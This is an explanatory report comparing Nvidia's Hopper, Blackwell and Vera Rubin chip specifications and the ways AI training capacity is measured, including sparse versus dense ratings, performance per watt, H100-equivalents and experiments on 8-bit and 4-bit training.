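# Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips and the growth of AI training capacity

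## How AI training capacity is counted

Nvidia designs most of the processors that companies use to train AI models. By the last quarter of 2025 it accounted for about half of the AI chips sold worldwide and more than 66% of their combined computing power, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI. Since 2022 Nvidia has released three generations of these chips, Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin, and each does far more arithmetic per second than the one before. The increase in training capacity is harder to measure because it depends on whether one counts theoretical arithmetic speed, speed in a test, output per unit of electricity or the number of models trained.

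### What a GPU does during training

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, applies the same simple operation to thousands of numbers at once, which suits pixels and suits neural networks even better. A language model is a huge collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in grids called matrices. During training, the GPU takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), multiplies the numbers that represent those tokens by one matrix after another, and predicts each next token. It then works backward through the same matrices to compute how a small change in each parameter would have altered the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. A large training run repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

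Nearly all the arithmetic in the training loop is matrix multiplication. Most large language models today are transformers, which alternate attention layers (where each token's numbers are updated with information from other tokens) with feed-forward layers. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) attributes about two-thirds of a transformer layer's parameters and operations to the feed-forward part, which is almost entirely matrix multiplication. Multiplying two square matrices with *n* rows produces *n*² results, each a sum of *n* products, which takes roughly 2*n*³ operations. No result depends on any other, so thousands of circuits can work in parallel. Nvidia's GPUs include dedicated circuits for matrix multiplication, called Tensor Cores.

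A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of numbers with fractional parts. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs per second. A teraFLOP/s is a trillion per second, and a petaFLOP/s is a thousand trillion.

### Number formats and two kinds of rating

A chip has a different rated speed for each number format, and the formats differ in how many bits they use per number. BF16 uses 16, FP8 uses 8, and NVFP4, Nvidia's newest, uses 4, which allows only sixteen bit patterns. Using fewer bits makes each operation less exact but faster, because the circuits are smaller and more numbers fit through the same wires. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the speed. Epoch AI counts lower precision among the main sources of past gains, but says most of the easy gains were gone by 2025 because common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, leaving little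 or no room to go lower.

Ratings also come in dense and sparse versions. A dense rating counts every operation, while a sparse rating assumes that the chip can skip some of them because the numbers are zero. In the usual pattern, two of every four numbers are zero, so the sparse figure is about twice the dense one. Patel and Singh call this a recurring source of confusion, since vendors' headline figures typically assume sparsity. In its current specifications for Rubin, NVIDIA labels the 4-bit rating for inference (running a finished model) as sparse and all the training ratings as dense. Comparing a new chip's sparse figure with an old chip's dense one makes the gain look about twice as large as it is.

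### Memory and links

The parameters of a large model do not fit inside the processor. They sit in high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, stacks of memory chips right beside it, and the processor has to fetch them before it can multiply anything. Engineers describe the resulting limit with the roofline model:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte fetched)

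A hypothetical chip that peaks at 1,000 teraFLOP/s and reads 4 terabytes per second from memory must perform at least 250 operations on every byte it fetches to run at full speed. Large matrix products exceed this ratio because the number of operations grows with the cube of the matrix's size, while the data grows only with the square. Attention is harder to run near peak speed. Patel and Singh report that a well-tuned matrix multiplication reaches 80–90% of the H100's peak, compared with about 35% for FlashAttention-2, an optimized routine for the attention step.

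Generating text depends even more on memory bandwidth. The model produces one token at a time, and for each one the chip may have to read the model's parameters from memory, use them once, and then read them again for the next token. This used to matter only for inference, but it now affects training too, because developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a task and a scoring process decides which of them should shape the next adjustment to the model.

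Frontier models also exceed the memory of any one GPU, so developers split them. They may slice each matrix across GPUs, which then have to exchange results in every layer, or they may put different layers on different GPUs. They also run many copies of the model on different text and combine the copies' adjustments after each step. Patel and Singh note that communication can dominate when a model is split far enough.

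How much this slows training depends on which connections carry the data. NVLink is Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs in the same server or rack. Between racks, data travels over a much slower data center network (InfiniBand or Ethernet). Nvidia gives each Rubin GPU 19.2 terabytes per second of bandwidth to its own memory, 3 over NVLink and 0.45 over the network, so bandwidth falls by a factor of six or seven at each step away from the chip. The number of GPUs that NVLink joins therefore matters a lot, because with 72 in one group, developers can keep the heaviest exchanges of data off the network.

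A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parts, the experts, for each token. Mixtral, an open model of this type, uses 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters per token. This reduces the arithmetic, but all the experts must stay in memory, and tokens have to travel to whichever GPU holds the expert they need.

### The products in order

In the table below, dates for chips up to 2025 come from *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025). The Rubin entries come from Nvidia and press reports.

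| Generation | Product | First shipments | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | H100 | Late 2022 | The most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024 |
| Hopper | H200 | 2024 | An H100 with more and faster memory |
| Blackwell | B200, GB200 | Late 2024 | B200 is the GPU; GB200 pairs two of them with one Grace processor |
| Blackwell Ultra | B300, GB300 | Mid-2025 | A mid-cycle upgrade, with more memory |
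| Rubin | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Quarter ended October 25, 2026 | 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors in one rack |
| Rubin Ultra | Kyber rack | Not yet shipped | 144 GPUs in one rack |

Most Blackwell chips go into liquid-cooled racks called NVL72, in which NVLink connects 72 GPUs so that they can work on one model together. Each GPU in these racks is rated about 10% higher than the standalone version, so the rating of "a Blackwell GPU" depends on which version is meant.

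A Blackwell GPU contains two silicon dies, and Nvidia sometimes counts each die as a GPU. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, but You and colleagues worked out from the small print that he was counting dies, which meant three million two-die GPUs. An NVL72 rack likewise holds 72 GPUs, or 144 if each die is counted.

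Nvidia formally launched Vera Rubin at the CES trade show in January 2026, with delivery planned for the second half of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. Nvidia met that schedule, reporting in its November 17 results that the rack had shipped.

The release date of Rubin Ultra is in dispute. Nvidia had planned the chip for 2027 and designed the new Kyber rack to house it. In July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had slipped by more than twelve months, to 2028, according to The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (2026). The reported cause was the midplane, a large circuit board inside the rack. James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, added that Nvidia had dropped a stopgap design after customers pushed back,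 which left it without a proven way to scale Rubin Ultra beyond the current rack. Nvidia denied any delay and said its roadmap was unchanged, Li (2026) reported a few days later in *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*. In November Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, again said the roadmap was on track. If SemiAnalysis is right, the chip may still arrive on time but in groups of 72 instead of 144, and a forecast that assumes the larger group would overstate training capacity for models that rely heavily on NVLink.

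### From chips to training compute

Training compute is the total number of operations that go into training a model. For a run that has a cluster to itself, it follows from four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × rated speed × utilization × running time

Utilization is the share of the rated speed that the run achieves. Running time is the time the cluster spends working, which is shorter than calendar time whenever hardware fails and the run has to restart.

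In a hypothetical example, a cluster of 10,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (one petaFLOP/s), runs for 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, at 40% utilization. It performs 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 10⁷ = 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If chips rated three times as fast replace these, but utilization falls to 30% because memory and links improve less than arithmetic speed, the cluster performs 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time, which is 2.25 times as much rather than 3 times.

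Total training compute can also be estimated from the model's size and the number of training tokens. A dense transformer needs about six operations per parameter per token: a multiplication and an addition in the forward pass, and four operations in the backward pass. The total is about 6 times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Patel and Singh use this method to estimate that Llama 3 70B, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The hypothetical cluster's 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be enough to train a 400-billion-parameter model on about 17 trillion tokens. For a mixture-of-experts model, the calculation includes only the parameters used for each token. The method fits reinforcement learning poorly, because generating an attempt takes a forward pass without a backward one, and a developer may discard many of the attempts.

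Researchers who know a model's size and how much text it was trained on can therefore calculate utilization by computing the number of operations and dividing it by chips × rated speed × running time. They need to state which rating they used, because a run that reaches 40% of a chip's 16-bit rating reaches only about 20% of its 8-bit rating.

Electricity does not appear in the formula, although it often limits how many chips a company can run. Performance per watt is operations per second, or useful output, divided by power, and the power figure also needs a label saying what it covers. A chip's power rating covers only the chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that a whole data center draws roughly twice the combined rating of its chips, because servers, networking and cooling also need power.

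### H100-equivalents

The usual unit for adding up different chips is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI calculates the total by dividing a chip's dense 8-bit speed by that of the H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU, a rival AI chip, performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI chose the H100 because it is familiar, and 8-bit formats because it understands that the major labs now widely use them for training as well as inference. It calls the unit an imperfect proxy based on paper specifications.

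H100-equivalents are based only on arithmetic speed, so they leave out any benefit to training from better memory or faster links between GPUs. The H200 counts as exactly one H100-equivalent because it matches the H100's arithmetic speed, even though it has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80 and reads it over 40% faster. Likewise, 72 GPUs in one NVLink group count the same as 72 GPUs of equal speed scattered across a building.

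Capacity counts also leave out differences in software. AMD's MI300X is rated about a third faster than the H100 at 16-bit arithmetic, but in independent tests it reached less than half its rating and ran slower than the H100. Patel and Singh attribute this to AMD's less mature software.

The choice of number format can also change the count. Epoch AI argues that it rarely matters, because speed usually doubles each time the bits halve, but Rubin is an exception. Its dense training rating more than quadruples, from 4 petaFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic to 17.5 in 8-bit. One Rubin GPU therefore counts as about nine H100s in 8-bit arithmetic and about four in 16-bit. A lab that manages to train in 4-bit on Blackwell or Rubin also gains speed that the unit, which is fixed at 8 bits, does not count.

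In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index of inference capacity that counts memory and the links between chips as well as compute. By that measure, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Training depends more on arithmetic than inference does, so counting compute alone probably distorts estimates of training capacity less, but the distortion may not be small.

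Totals in H100-equivalents usually count chips sold, including those not yet installed. Delivered compute is a narrower measure, equal to rated speed times utilization times the time the cluster is running.

### Effective training compute

Effective training compute counts better training methods as extra compute by multiplying delivered compute by gains in algorithmic efficiency. If the hypothetical cluster delivers its 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and researchers have meanwhile found a method that reaches the same quality with half the operations, the effective figure is 8 × 10²⁵ operations of the old method. An effective figure therefore needs a baseline method and a date. The multiplier is substantial. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* judges that training and inference efficiency are improving fast enough for smaller, cheaper models to quickly match today's frontier.

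Some gains in AI training depend on both hardware and algorithms. Training in 4-bit arithmetic needs a chip with fast 4-bit circuits and a method that keeps rounding errors from ruining the model. Mixture-of-experts is a change of method, but it helps only if the links between chips can carry the extra traffic. A lab could count such gains under either hardware or algorithms, so multiplying a hardware estimate by an algorithmic one may count them twice.

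## What the specification sheets show for Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

Nvidia lists dense training speeds for Rubin but mostly sparse ratings for Hopper and Blackwell. For example, it gives the H100 a sparse FP8 rating of 3,958 teraFLOP/s, twice the dense figure. The FPS Review's news report *NVIDIA Announces Hopper Architecture and H100 GPU* reprinted Nvidia's preliminary table, which gave both the sparse rating, 4,000 teraFLOP/s, and the dense one, 2,000.

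Nvidia's rack pages are misleading when read together because they list sparse speeds for the GB200 NVL72 and dense speeds for Vera Rubin. In FP8, a Rubin rack's rated dense speed is 1,260 petaFLOP/s, 3.5 times the GB200 rack's 360. The pages make the gain look like 1.75 times because they list the GB200 rack at its sparse speed of 720. In BF16, they list 360 for the GB200 rack and 288 for the Rubin rack, although the Rubin rack's dense speed is 60% higher.

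Halving the sparse speed does not always give the dense speed. NVIDIA rates the GB300 rack at 1,440 petaFLOP/s sparse and 1,080 dense in 4-bit arithmetic, because Blackwell Ultra raised the dense speed without changing the sparse one.

The table below gives all figures per GPU, on the dense basis. The B200 speeds and memory size are Nvidia's figures as reproduced by Exxact, a server vendor. Most of the remaining Hopper and Blackwell entries come from a comparison Nvidia published with Blackwell Ultra.

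| | H100 | B200 | GB200 | GB300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, petaFLOP/s | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| FP8, petaFLOP/s | 2.0 | 4.5 | 5 | 5 | 17.5 |
| NVFP4, petaFLOP/s | none | 9 | 10 | 15 | 35 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 80 | 192 | 186 | 288 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes/s | 3.35 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 19.2 |
| NVLink bandwidth, terabytes/s | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Maximum chip power, watts | 700 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 2,300 |
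| Transistors, billions | 80 | 208 | 208 | 208 | 336 |
| Compute dies | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Area of compute dies, mm² (approximate) | 800 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| TSMC process | 4N | 4NP | 4NP | 4NP | 3 nm |

Rubin's power draw is the least certain of the important figures here. Nvidia's specification tables list power for Hopper and Blackwell but not for Rubin. The 2,300-watt figure comes from Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026). *Vera Rubin*, their SemiAnalysis study of the platform, also gives 1,000 to 1,400 watts for the various Blackwell chips. Tom's Hardware, citing the investment bank KeyBanc, reported the same figure for Rubin and described it as an increase from the 1,800 watts Nvidia had originally announced. Nvidia reportedly raised it to stay clearly ahead of AMD's MI455X, a rival chip expected to draw about 1,700 watts.

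Chu and colleagues explain that both numbers circulate because Nvidia ships the same chip with two default power settings. Max-P, at 2,300 watts, gives the highest speed, and Max-Q, at 1,800 watts, gives the best speed per watt. Customers can also set their own limit below 2,300 watts. The 2,300-watt figure is therefore the one to compare with the maximum ratings of the older chips, though many Rubin GPUs will run below it.

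### Gains per chip

The gain from one generation to the next depends on which row of the table one uses.

| Step | BF16 | FP8 | Fastest format |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 to GB200 | 2.5× | 2.5× | 5.1× |
| GB200 to GB300 | 1× | 1× | 1.5× |
| GB300 to Rubin | 1.6× | 3.5× | 2.3× |
| GB200 to Rubin | 1.6× | 3.5× | 3.5× |
| H100 to Rubin | 4.0× | 8.8× | 17.7× |

The last column compares the chips in their fastest dense formats, which are FP8 for the H100, since Hopper has no 4-bit circuits, and NVFP4 for the rest. Nvidia makes the same comparison when it says Blackwell Ultra has 7.5 times the H100's speed, dividing 15 petaFLOP/s in 4-bit by 2 petaFLOP/s in 8-bit. This is fair only for a developer who trained in 8-bit on Hopper and can now train in 4-bit. The experiments on low-precision training have to show whether developers can do that.

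A lab that trains in BF16 or FP8 gets no more rated arithmetic performance from a GB300, which uses Blackwell Ultra GPUs, than from a GB200. The GB300 does have 50% more memory and computes attention faster, but each GPU uses 200 more watts.

Over the four years between the first H100 shipments and the first Rubin racks, rated speed per chip grew by an average of 42% a year in BF16 and 72% a year in FP8. In each chip's fastest format, it doubled every year. Extrapolating the highest of these rates for another four years gives more than four times as much speed as extrapolating the lowest.

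### Where the gains come from

Nvidia has long gained more performance from changing what its chips compute than from better manufacturing. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2023, Bill Dally, the company's chief scientist, broke down roughly a decade of progress. Nvidia's top GPU of 2012 performed about 4 trillion operations per second on neural networks, and the H100 performs about 4,000 trillion. Dally attributed a factor of 16 of that thousandfold gain to number formats, which had shrunk from 32 bits to 8, and 12.5 to instructions that do more arithmetic in one step. Manufacturing contributed 2.5 and sparsity 2. The H100's headline rating includes the doubling from sparsity, so the gain on dense calculations was closer to 500-fold.

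More silicon, which is not on Dally's list, contributed the most to the step from Hopper to Blackwell. Chipmakers print circuits onto a wafer by shining light through a mask, and the machine can expose only a limited area at once. valley.town's *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 2*, a Korean commentary, puts that limit at about 800 square millimeters per die. The H100's single die was already close to the limit, so for Blackwell Nvidia put two dies in one package. The link between them carries 10 terabytes per second, more than the chip's memory can supply, and software treats the pair as a single GPU.

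Blackwell's two dies doubled the area, and somewhat tighter packing gave it 2.6 times as many transistors as Hopper. Speed in BF16 and FP8 rose 2.5 times, so each transistor did about as much 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic as before. The manufacturing process contributed little, since Blackwell's 4NP is a refinement of Hopper's 4N. Blackwell's circuit design added the ability to run 4-bit arithmetic at twice the 8-bit speed.

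Rubin keeps the two-die layout and the same area, so its gains had to come from elsewhere. Chu and colleagues trace the jump from 10 to 35 petaFLOP/s in 4-bit to three changes. Nvidia raised the number of streaming multiprocessors, the repeated blocks that contain the Tensor Cores, from 160 to 224. It doubled the number of products each block can compute per clock tick. And it raised the clock speed from 1.90 to 2.38 gigahertz. The three multiply to 1.4 × 2 × 1.25 = 3.5, and the rating can be rebuilt from them, counting each multiply-and-add as two operations:

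224 blocks × 32,768 multiply-adds × 2 × 2.38 × 10⁹ ticks per second ≈ 35 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

Rubin has room for the extra blocks because its 3-nanometer process fits 336 billion transistors, up from 208 billion in Blackwell. Nvidia also moved the circuits that handle connections from the main dies to small separate ones. When Nvidia announced the design in 2025, SemiAnalysis pointed out that this frees space on the main dies for computing.

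Each entry in the result of a matrix multiplication is a long sum of products, and a Tensor Core adds up a fixed number of those products in one instruction. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) report in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* that the doubled width lets Rubin's Tensor Cores add up twice as many products at once as Blackwell's, so in theory a multiplication needs half as many clock cycles. In an example from NVIDIA, a matrix multiplication that took four passes on Blackwell takes two on Rubin. Blackwell Ultra got its 50% gain in 4-bit from an instruction that handles one and a half times as many products, which Ibarra and colleagues call awkward.

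Nvidia widened Rubin's Tensor Cores only for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. In BF16 they do the same work per clock cycle as Blackwell's, so the speedup comes only from having 1.4 times as many blocks and a clock 1.25 times as fast. Together these should bring Rubin to about 4.4 petaFLOP/s, 1.75 times Blackwell's speed. Nvidia lists 4, a gain of 1.6 times, so either it rounded down or the chip runs more slowly in that format. Chu and colleagues interpret the focus on 8-bit and 4-bit numbers as a bet by Nvidia that most training and inference will move to those formats.

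All three generations perform about 12 teraFLOP/s per billion transistors in BF16. In FP8, Hopper reaches 25, Blackwell 24 and Rubin 52. Over four years of development, 16-bit training speed therefore rose almost entirely because the chips gained transistors, while speed per transistor improved only at low precision.

FLOP/s ratings leave out some of the chip's work. Attention includes a step called softmax, which turns raw scores into weights by computing many exponentials on a separate set of circuits. Between Hopper and Blackwell, Nvidia raised matrix speed 2.5 times but exponential speed only from 4.5 to 5 trillion per second. Blackwell Ultra more than doubled that, to 10.7 trillion. Per block and per clock cycle, Rubin matches Blackwell Ultra in 32-bit exponentials and doubles it in 16-bit ones. With more blocks and a faster clock, Rubin reaches at least 3.5 times Blackwell's exponential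 speed, the same factor as its gain in 8-bit matrix speed. Softmax should therefore not make attention fall further behind the rating on Rubin than it did on Blackwell.

How soon developers can reach the rated speeds also depends on software. Engineers had to rewrite their low-level routines from scratch when they moved from Hopper to Blackwell. Ibarra and colleagues regard Rubin as a small architectural change, and Blackwell's routines run on it unchanged, which helps early customers. But those routines were not written for Rubin's wider Tensor Cores, so engineers will still have to tune or rewrite them to get near 35 petaFLOP/s.

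### Gains per watt

Much of the remaining gain per chip comes from drawing more power. A Rubin GPU at its maximum setting is 4 times as fast as an H100 in BF16 but draws 3.3 times as much power, so its speed per watt in that format is only about 1.2 times as high.

Dividing each dense rating by the chip's maximum power gives the following, in teraFLOP/s per watt:

| | H100 | GB200 | GB300 | Rubin |
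|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| FP8 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| NVFP4 | none | 8.3 | 10.7 | 15.2 |

SemiAnalysis put the gain in dense FP8 speed per watt at about 47% from Hopper to Blackwell and nearly 83% from Blackwell to Rubin, according to gu-log's blog post *NVIDIA's Compute Magic*. Dividing Nvidia's 8-bit speed ratings by 700, 1,200 and 2,300 watts gives exactly these gains. This supports 2,300 watts as the figure SemiAnalysis used for Rubin, and it means the percentages compare Nvidia's ratings, not measurements of running chips.

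The blog's author took the two percentages as a sign that Nvidia's efficiency is improving faster, which is true only in FP8. A lab that moves from 8-bit training on the H100 to 4-bit on the GB200 gets 2.9 times the speed per watt, and moving on to Rubin multiplies that by 1.8, so its progress slowed. In BF16, speed per watt rose 47% from the H100 to the GB200 and then fell with Rubin.

The comparison also does not include Blackwell Ultra (GB300), which is 14% less efficient than the GB200 in BF16 and FP8 because it draws more power for the same speed. Rubin's speed per watt is 2.1 times the GB300's in FP8 and 1.4 times in NVFP4.

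At 2,300 watts, Rubin delivers 17% less BF16 speed per watt than the GB200 and 3% less than the GB300, which is an odd result for a chip on a newer process. If Nvidia rounded the BF16 rating down from 4.4 petaFLOP/s, Rubin would still be 9% behind the GB200 but 7% ahead of the GB300.

The power setting matters more. Raising a chip's clock usually requires raising its voltage too, so power grows faster than speed. The GB200 uses the same silicon as the standalone B200, but it is 11% faster and draws 20% more power. Chu and colleagues say that switching Rubin from Max-Q to Max-P raises the whole rack's power draw by 20% and its speed by much less. At 1,800 watts the chip should therefore keep at least five-sixths of its top speed. That gives it a BF16 speed of between 1.9 and 2.2 teraFLOP/s per watt, compared with 2.1 for the GB200.

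BF16 efficiency is roughly flat from Blackwell to Rubin, even when Rubin runs at Max-Q, its most power-efficient setting. The true comparison is probably a little worse for Rubin, because customers can also lower the power limit on a Blackwell GPU, and several large cloud companies and labs already do. By the same reasoning, Rubin at Max-Q is 1.9 to 2.3 times as efficient as the GB200 in FP8, so Rubin is clearly more efficient in that format at either power setting.

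Over the four years from the H100 to Rubin, rated speed per watt of chip power rose about 5% a year in BF16, 28% a year in FP8 and 52% a year for a lab that went from 8-bit to 4-bit. These rates are more useful than the gains per chip to a company with a fixed supply of electricity, though they cover only the GPU's own power.

### How Rubin's published figures changed

Nvidia first gave figures for Rubin at its developer conference in March 2025, nearly two years before most customers could expect to get one, and has revised them several times since. It has also renamed the rack, which it called Vera Rubin NVL144 in 2025 and now calls Vera Rubin NVL72. The rack has 72 GPU packages under either name. The 144 in the earlier name was the number of dies, which is also how Huang counted Blackwell shipments. Chu and colleagues report that Nvidia went back to counting packages in late December 2025,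 just before the formal launch.

The old name can easily cause errors. Nvidia's 2025 figure of 1.2 exaflops (1,200 petaFLOP/s) of FP8 training speed per rack works out to 16.7 petaFLOP/s per GPU when divided by 72, and half that when divided by 144. The Kyber rack planned for Rubin Ultra would add to the confusion, because it would hold 144 GPUs in today's sense of the word.

Rubin's arithmetic ratings have barely changed. The 8-bit rating rose by 5%, from 16.7 to 17.5 petaFLOP/s per GPU. The 4-bit rating was less clear. Nvidia advertised 3.6 exaflops per rack for inference, or 50 petaFLOP/s per GPU, which SemiAnalysis at first took to be a dense rating. Later in 2025 SemiAnalysis put the dense speed at 33.3 petaFLOP/s, and at the January 2026 launch Nvidia listed 35 for training and 50 for inference. Nvidia had also promised 3.3 times the performance of a GB300 rack, which matches Rubin's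 50 divided by Blackwell Ultra's dense 15. The gain is 2.3 times when both ratings are dense.

Rubin reaches 50 petaflops only by skipping calculations, so the figure is of no use for estimating training capacity. The older sparsity scheme required developers to force half of a model's parameters to zero, which hurt accuracy, and hardly anyone used it. In February 2026, Chu and colleagues described Rubin's replacement as hardware that detects zeros in the data as it passes through and skips only those, which should leave accuracy intact. By July, however, Ibarra and colleagues wrote that in attention the chip can keep two of every four intermediate values and discard the rest, and that Nvidia had published no data on how this affects accuracy. Under either account, the speed depends on how many values the chip can skip, and many engineers doubt that it will come near 50 petaflops.

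Rubin's stated memory bandwidth changed much more than its stated arithmetic speed. Nvidia advertised 13 terabytes per second per GPU in March 2025, SemiAnalysis gave 20.5 later that year, and Nvidia listed 22 when it launched the chip in January 2026. Chu and colleagues attribute the increase to competition with AMD, which led Nvidia to ask its memory suppliers for speeds well above the industry standard for HBM4, the new generation of high-bandwidth memory. They said the suppliers were struggling and that early shipments would probably run at closer to 20. Nvidia still listed 22 in July 2026, but its current page lists 19.2.

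The drop from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second corresponds to slower signaling on the same wires. HBM4 doubles the width of the memory connection, to 16,384 bits across the chip's eight stacks. At that width, 22 terabytes per second requires 10.8 billion transfers per second on each wire, and 19.2 terabytes per second requires about 9.4 billion. The lower rate fits the supply problems that Chu and colleagues described, although Nvidia lists the new number without giving a reason.

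Nvidia cut the NVLink figure as well, from 3.6 terabytes per second per GPU at launch to 3 now. Rubin was supposed to double Blackwell's bandwidth between GPUs, but now offers 1.67 times as much. Its memory bandwidth is 2.4 times Blackwell's, down from 2.75 times at launch. These are still big improvements, but the 8-bit arithmetic that relies on this bandwidth for data is 3.5 times as fast.

Under the roofline model, an H100 must perform about 590 operations on every byte it reads from memory to run at its full FP8 speed, and a GB200 about 625. Rubin needs about 910 with its current specifications, up from about 795 with the launch figures. The ratio of FP8 operations to bytes sent between GPUs over NVLink rises from 2,800 on the GB200 to 5,800 on Rubin. A lab whose training relies heavily on attention, mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning should therefore expect a Rubin GPU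 to be less than 3.5 times as fast as a GB200 GPU. Rubin's count in H100-equivalents stayed at 8.8 when Nvidia lowered the chip's memory and NVLink bandwidths.

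## Experiments on training in 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic

Most of Rubin's rated gain over Blackwell is in FP8 and NVFP4, so a lab benefits fully only if it can train in those formats without harming the model. Researchers check this by training the same model twice, once in low precision and once in BF16 or FP8, and comparing their losses. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A loss gap of 1% means the low-precision model's loss was 1% higher.

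### What the GPU rounds

Most of a model's arithmetic happens in linear layers, each of which needs three matrix multiplications per training step. In the forward pass, the GPU multiplies the layer's matrix of weights (the model's parameters) by its input activations, the numbers that represent the text at that point in the model. In the backward pass, it multiplies the same weights by the gradients, which measure how the error would change if the layer's outputs changed, and passes the result to the previous layer. It then multiplies the gradients by the activations to calculate how to adjust the weights.

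Low-precision training rounds the weights, activations and gradients just before the Tensor Cores multiply them. The Tensor Cores add the products at higher precision and return the sums in BF16 or FP32, a 32-bit format.

The optimizer, the software that adjusts the weights, works on an FP32 copy of them. An adjustment is usually too small to move a 4-bit weight to the next available value, so without the FP32 copy most adjustments would be lost to rounding. Nvidia also keeps the normalization steps, the output layer and the multiplications inside attention in BF16 or FP32, according to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia's first full account of the method.

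### How NVFP4 shares scale factors

A 4-bit number in NVFP4 can have only eight absolute values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Real weights and gradients rarely fit that range, so the GPU first rescales them in blocks of 16, using one scale factor per block to turn the block's largest absolute value into 6.

Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.012, which makes the scale factor 0.002. Another number in the block, 0.0052, becomes 2.6 after division and rounds to 3, which the chip multiplies by the scale factor to get 0.006. A third, 0.0004, becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero. NVFP4 stores each scale factor in 8 bits, so each number takes 4.5 bits on average. An additional FP32 scale factor for the whole matrix keeps the 8-bit factors within their range.

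MXFP4, an open industry format, is coarser. Its blocks hold 32 numbers and its scale factors can only be powers of two, so the largest number in a block is often scaled to well below 6, leaving part of the range unused.

Outliers do the most damage. If one number in the example block were 0.12, the scale factor would rise to 0.02, and every number smaller than 0.005 would round to zero. Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, traced outliers to particular parts of a model, such as the softmax step in attention. The outliers shift position early in training and later settle into a few fixed channels.

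Nvidia's recipe has several defenses against rounding errors:

- Weights share scale factors in squares of 16 by 16, so the forward and backward passes use identical rounded weights. Otherwise the gradients would belong to a slightly different model from the one that made the prediction.
- Before it computes the weight adjustments, the GPU mixes each group of 16 activations and 16 gradients with a Hadamard matrix, which spreads an outlier over the whole group. The mixing cancels out when the GPU multiplies the two.
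- Gradients round at random. A value of 2.6 becomes 3 with a probability of 60% and 2 with a probability of 40%, which is right on average. Rounding to the nearest value would keep erasing the smallest gradients.
- About 15% of the linear layers, mostly at the end of the network, stay in BF16.

When Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model without the squares, the mixing or the random rounding, the loss was worse. When it put every linear layer in 4 bits, training diverged (the loss shot up instead of falling).

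### FP8 on Hopper

In 2024, the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek showed that 8-bit training works for very large models by training DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, in FP8 on Hopper GPUs. According to *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026), this was the first successful FP8 training at that scale with block-wise scale factors. DeepSeek says in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) that it first compared variants of the method on models of 16 and 230 billion parameters, and that no open large model had used FP8 training before.

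FP8 training was difficult on Hopper because its Tensor Cores keep only about 14 bits when adding up 8-bit products. DeepSeek wrote its own routines to move the partial sums into FP32 at regular intervals and gave every group of 128 numbers its own scale factor. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), it kept the embeddings, normalization, attention operators, output layer and the router that picks experts at higher precision. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) takes this custom work as a sign that earlier FP8 methods were not stable enough to save money. By September 2025 Nvidia was calling FP8 training widely adopted, and it used FP8 as the baseline for its main 4-bit experiment.

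### The quality cost of 4-bit training

In that experiment Nvidia trained its 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. The gap between the 4-bit model's loss and the FP8 model's stayed below 1% for most of the run and widened to slightly above 1.5% near the end, when the optimizer makes smaller adjustments. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model did three points better on a set of school math problems and about three points worse on two coding tests, which Nvidia suspects is noise. With that much variation, the benchmarks could not have revealed a small loss of quality.

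The 2025 experiment also doesn't show how fast 4-bit training is, because Nvidia only simulated the format by rounding the numbers to 4 bits and then multiplying them in BF16. Nvidia switched to real 4-bit multiplications for its Nemotron 3 family of open mixture-of-experts models, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025).

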